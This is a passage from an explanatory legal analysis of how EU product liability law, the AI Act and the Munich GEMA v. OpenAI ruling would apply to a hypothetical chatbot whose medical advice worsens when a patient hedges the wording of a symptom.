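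Congress has not settled the matter nationally. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It was not law as of 4 December 2026. The act might help someone like Walters, or a child whose parent relied on bad advice, if courts counted a false answer as an "action". It would do little for the patient, who typed the message and is therefore a user rather than a third party.

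## Applying European product liability and AI rules

From 9 December 2026, people in the European Union should find it easier to claim compensation for harm from a chatbot. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Like strict liability in the United States, it makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took care. It also defines software as a product, while American courts are still debating whether software is one. The recitals, explanatory notes at the start of the text, add that this includes AI systems and software used over the internet.

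The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires companies to take precautions against harm. It doesn't provide compensation for victims, but a company's breach of it could help them prove a claim under the directive.

### When and where the directive applies

The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", while the old rules apply only to products from before that date. Neither would have covered a product released on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May.

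A chatbot already on the market stays under the old rules until a "substantial modification" makes it a new product. Unless safety law sets its own threshold, an update counts as substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the company's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. A company that puts a new model behind an old chatbot could therefore argue that the old rules still apply. Courts may have to settle this early, because companies update their models often.

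A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, so each of the 27 countries has to pass its own law. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August 2026, according to *EU Product Liability Directive*, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany passed its law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Other countries may have finished during the autumn, but some will almost certainly be late.

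If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there can't normally enforce the directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to sue the state for losses caused by its delay.

### Whether the chatbot is defective

Suppose the patient with painful swallowing lives in Germany and uses a chatbot released in 2027. The patient sends the hedged message about "some difficulty", the chatbot advises staying at home, and the delay makes the illness worse. Suppose also that in tests, the chatbot gives this bad advice on 40% of runs with the patient's wording, but on only 5% with nine other ordinary wordings of the same message.

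The patient has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The damage is the easiest to prove, because the directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the recitals, this refers to the expectations of the public at large, not those of one particular person. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product, the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users.

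Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and the recitals give as examples a machine operator's loss of concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. If the maker of a machine must expect distracted operators, a chatbot company must expect patients to play down their symptoms, which isn't misuse at all. Warnings also can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that the chatbot makes mistakes would not be enough to protect the company.

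The public can't expect a chatbot to be right every time, so a single bad answer would probably not prove a defect. The gap between 40% and 5% is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the model can usually recognise symptoms that need a doctor but often fails to because of a phrase that gives no medical reason for staying at home. A court can't find a product defective solely because a better one exists, but the patient here is comparing the same chatbot's answers to different wordings.

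If the chatbot failed on 40% of runs however the question was worded, the patient could still argue that it was unsafe, and the company could hardly blame the wording. The directive doesn't set a maximum failure rate, and no court has yet applied it to a chatbot.

The company might reply that the patient is complaining about information, which the recitals exclude, giving the content of media files and e-books as examples. In one case, an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021, under the old rules, that wrong advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product.

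As in the American case, the patient could answer that the fault lies in how the software works. The newspaper printed the same words for everybody, while the chatbot gave different advice for the same symptoms. According to the recitals, software can cause damage through its execution, and a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm. The patient seems to have the better argument, since covering AI systems would do little for chatbot users if every answer counted as mere information. But only the Court of Justice can settle the question for the whole EU.

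### Getting evidence and proving the link

A patient who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. Running the message and a few rewordings repeatedly, all fixed in advance, might be enough. The patient could then request the company's test results, the hidden instructions and the records of the model version. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. The company can likewise ask for the patient's evidence, such as the full chat log.

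The company may have to compile its results into a new document that the court can understand. But the recitals refer to compiling or classifying evidence that already exists, so the patient may not be able to make the company run new tests, and a company that never tested hedged messages would have little to disclose.

The directive also tells courts to presume a defect or a causal link in certain situations, unless the company proves otherwise.

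| Situation | What the court presumes | How it might apply to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect | The company withholds its tests of hedged messages |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The system lacks the logs that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect | Probably no help, because a plausible wrong answer is less obvious than the recitals' example of an exploding bottle |
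| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link | Delayed treatment is a typical result of telling ill people to stay at home |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | The patient can't explain why the model reacts to hedging |

The last presumption may be the most useful to the patient. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty and don't require claimants to explain how an AI system works. Requiring this would be unreasonable, since even researchers who can inspect a model's hidden states have only partly explained prompt sensitivity. The patient still has to show that the defect or causal link is likely. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to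 use there.

The failure rates also help the patient prove causation. The calculation used for the American claim gives at least an 87.5% chance that the patient would have avoided the bad answer if the model had treated the message like the other nine. The company could still rebut the presumption about delayed treatment, for example with a later message in which the patient wrote that they would never have gone to a doctor anyway.

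### What the company can reply

The directive has no separate misuse defence like the one OpenAI pleaded in California, but it allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. The recitals refer to negligence and give the example of someone who fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm. As under the American rules on shared fault, ignoring a direct question from the chatbot might count against the patient, but writing "some difficulty" should not.

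A company can't reduce its liability by blaming a third party. If a parent describes a child's fever carelessly and a defective chatbot gives bad advice, the parent's wording should not reduce the child's compensation. However, national law may let the company recover part of the money from the parent.

A company also can't use its terms of service to limit or exclude this liability. A cap such as Anthropic's $100 or six months' fees wouldn't affect the patient's claim, and a member state can't set its own cap.

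The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, regardless of what the company knew, and it applies to the whole period in which the company controlled the product. For a chatbot, that period lasts as long as the company can update it. This defence looks weak for prompt sensitivity, because researchers have published tests of it for years and anyone can send a message in ten wordings. Finland excludes the defence altogether, according to Reed Smith.

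Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product's release, but not if the defect came from software updates under their control. A company whose update made the chatbot worse at handling hedged messages would therefore remain liable.

If another company built the chatbot on the developer's model and sold it under its own name, the patient can claim against that company as the manufacturer. The patient can also claim the full amount from the developer if the model itself was defective. The developer has a defence if it proves that the seller's design caused the defect, such as hidden instructions that made the answers worse. Testing the model with and without those instructions would help show whether they were the cause. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as most leading developers are, the patient can also claim against the importer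 or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

### Losses the directive leaves out

In most failures caused by wording, people lose time or money, and the directive covers neither loss on its own. A traveller who misses a holiday because a chatbot didn't mention a visa has suffered what lawyers call pure economic loss. Jake Moffatt suffered the same kind of loss when he paid too much for his flight after following advice from Air Canada's chatbot. The directive also doesn't cover discrimination or breaches of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses.

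Only individuals can claim, not companies. Damage to property is covered unless the owner uses it exclusively for work, while data is excluded if it has any professional use. If an agent asked to tidy a folder deletes family photographs, the owner could claim the cost of restoring them, but a freelance designer who lost client files could not. If the owner could restore the photographs from a backup for free, there might be no loss to compensate.

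People with other losses can still use national contract and negligence law. EU consumer law also requires digital services to be fit for the purposes such services normally serve. That standard is closer to ordinary reliability than the directive's safety test is. Its main remedies are a repair, a lower price or the end of the contract, which would be worth little to someone who pays $20 a month and has missed an expensive holiday.

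The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Lawmakers disagree about whether to bring such rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". This is a good point about safety, but the new product liability directive already covers chargers and the injuries they cause. Whether AI companies should also pay for purely financial losses is a harder question.

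### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding which emergency patients need care first, and AI in some products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it about a headache.

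Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, even if another company trained the model inside it. Deployers are organisations and professionals that use a system in their work. Someone using a chatbot for personal reasons is neither, so the Act does not require them to write good prompts.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout its life. It must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with people. A triage system that changes its advice when patients hedge would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. But the article doesn't mention prompts or say what level is appropriate, so a provider might try to satisfy it with an average test score obtained using a single polished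 wording of each prompt.

Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A provider that knows its system does worse on hedged messages should therefore tell the hospital that uses it. The provider could leave the weakness in place and simply tell nurses not to hedge, but Article 9 limits this option by requiring providers to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible.

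Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign trained, competent people to oversee it. Deployers who control the input data must also make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. A hospital whose nurses type in patients' symptoms therefore bears some legal responsibility for what the prompts contain. This duty is reasonable for a professional organisation, which can train its nurses and give them a form with fields for the important symptoms. The requirement is much harder to read as a duty to find the wording that happens to get the best answers from a model.

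A deployer can also become a provider under Article 25 if it changes the purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. A hospital that uses a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to see first takes on the provider's duties, including those on accuracy and robustness. The original developer must then give the hospital the information and technical access it needs, unless the developer clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid this duty by banning such uses, leaving the hospital responsible for a model it can't inspect. The hospital's safest choice would be a system built and tested for triage.

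None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until they apply, a patient can't use a breach of Article 15 to have a defect presumed under the directive. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which the EU's code of practice is meant to help them meet.

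The amendment also loosened the duty on AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff, and others who operate AI for them, had sufficient AI literacy. The Commission had proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy. Article 26 will still require deployers of high-risk systems to have trained people overseeing those systems. Even the original Article 4 did not require customers to learn prompting, so a company could not use it to blame a patient for a badly worded message.

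### GEMA v. OpenAI

A German court has considered whether the user or the operator is responsible for a chatbot's output. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT reproduced large parts of nine song lyrics in response to simple requests. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court upheld most of GEMA's claims on 11 November 2025.

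OpenAI argued that users were responsible because ChatGPT could not have produced the lyrics without their input. The court rejected this, stating that "The defendants, not the users, are responsible" (quoted in Euronews, 2025). OpenAI's argument is too broad. Every chatbot answer requires a prompt, so under this argument operators would never be responsible for what their chatbots produce.

The court based its decision on who controls a model's output. According to a summary by BananaIP, it held that operators control what their models reproduce but can lose that control to a user who provokes an output, which a simple prompt does not do. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes the reasoning the same way and adds that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose the revenue it earned from them and pay damages. OpenAI could be fined up to €250,000 for each violation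 of the order to stop.

The distinction between asking and provoking resembles the one between ordinary wording and wording designed to defeat a safeguard, and the patient's message is plainly ordinary. But this was a copyright case about who had reproduced protected lyrics, and the court did not consider whether ChatGPT was safe or its answers reliable. It also dismissed the one claim about inaccurate output, GEMA's argument that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The patient could cite the court's reasoning about control, but the judgment doesn't show that an operator must pay for a wrong answer.

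An appeal against the judgment was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the music site laut.de, so a higher court could divide responsibility between operator and user differently.
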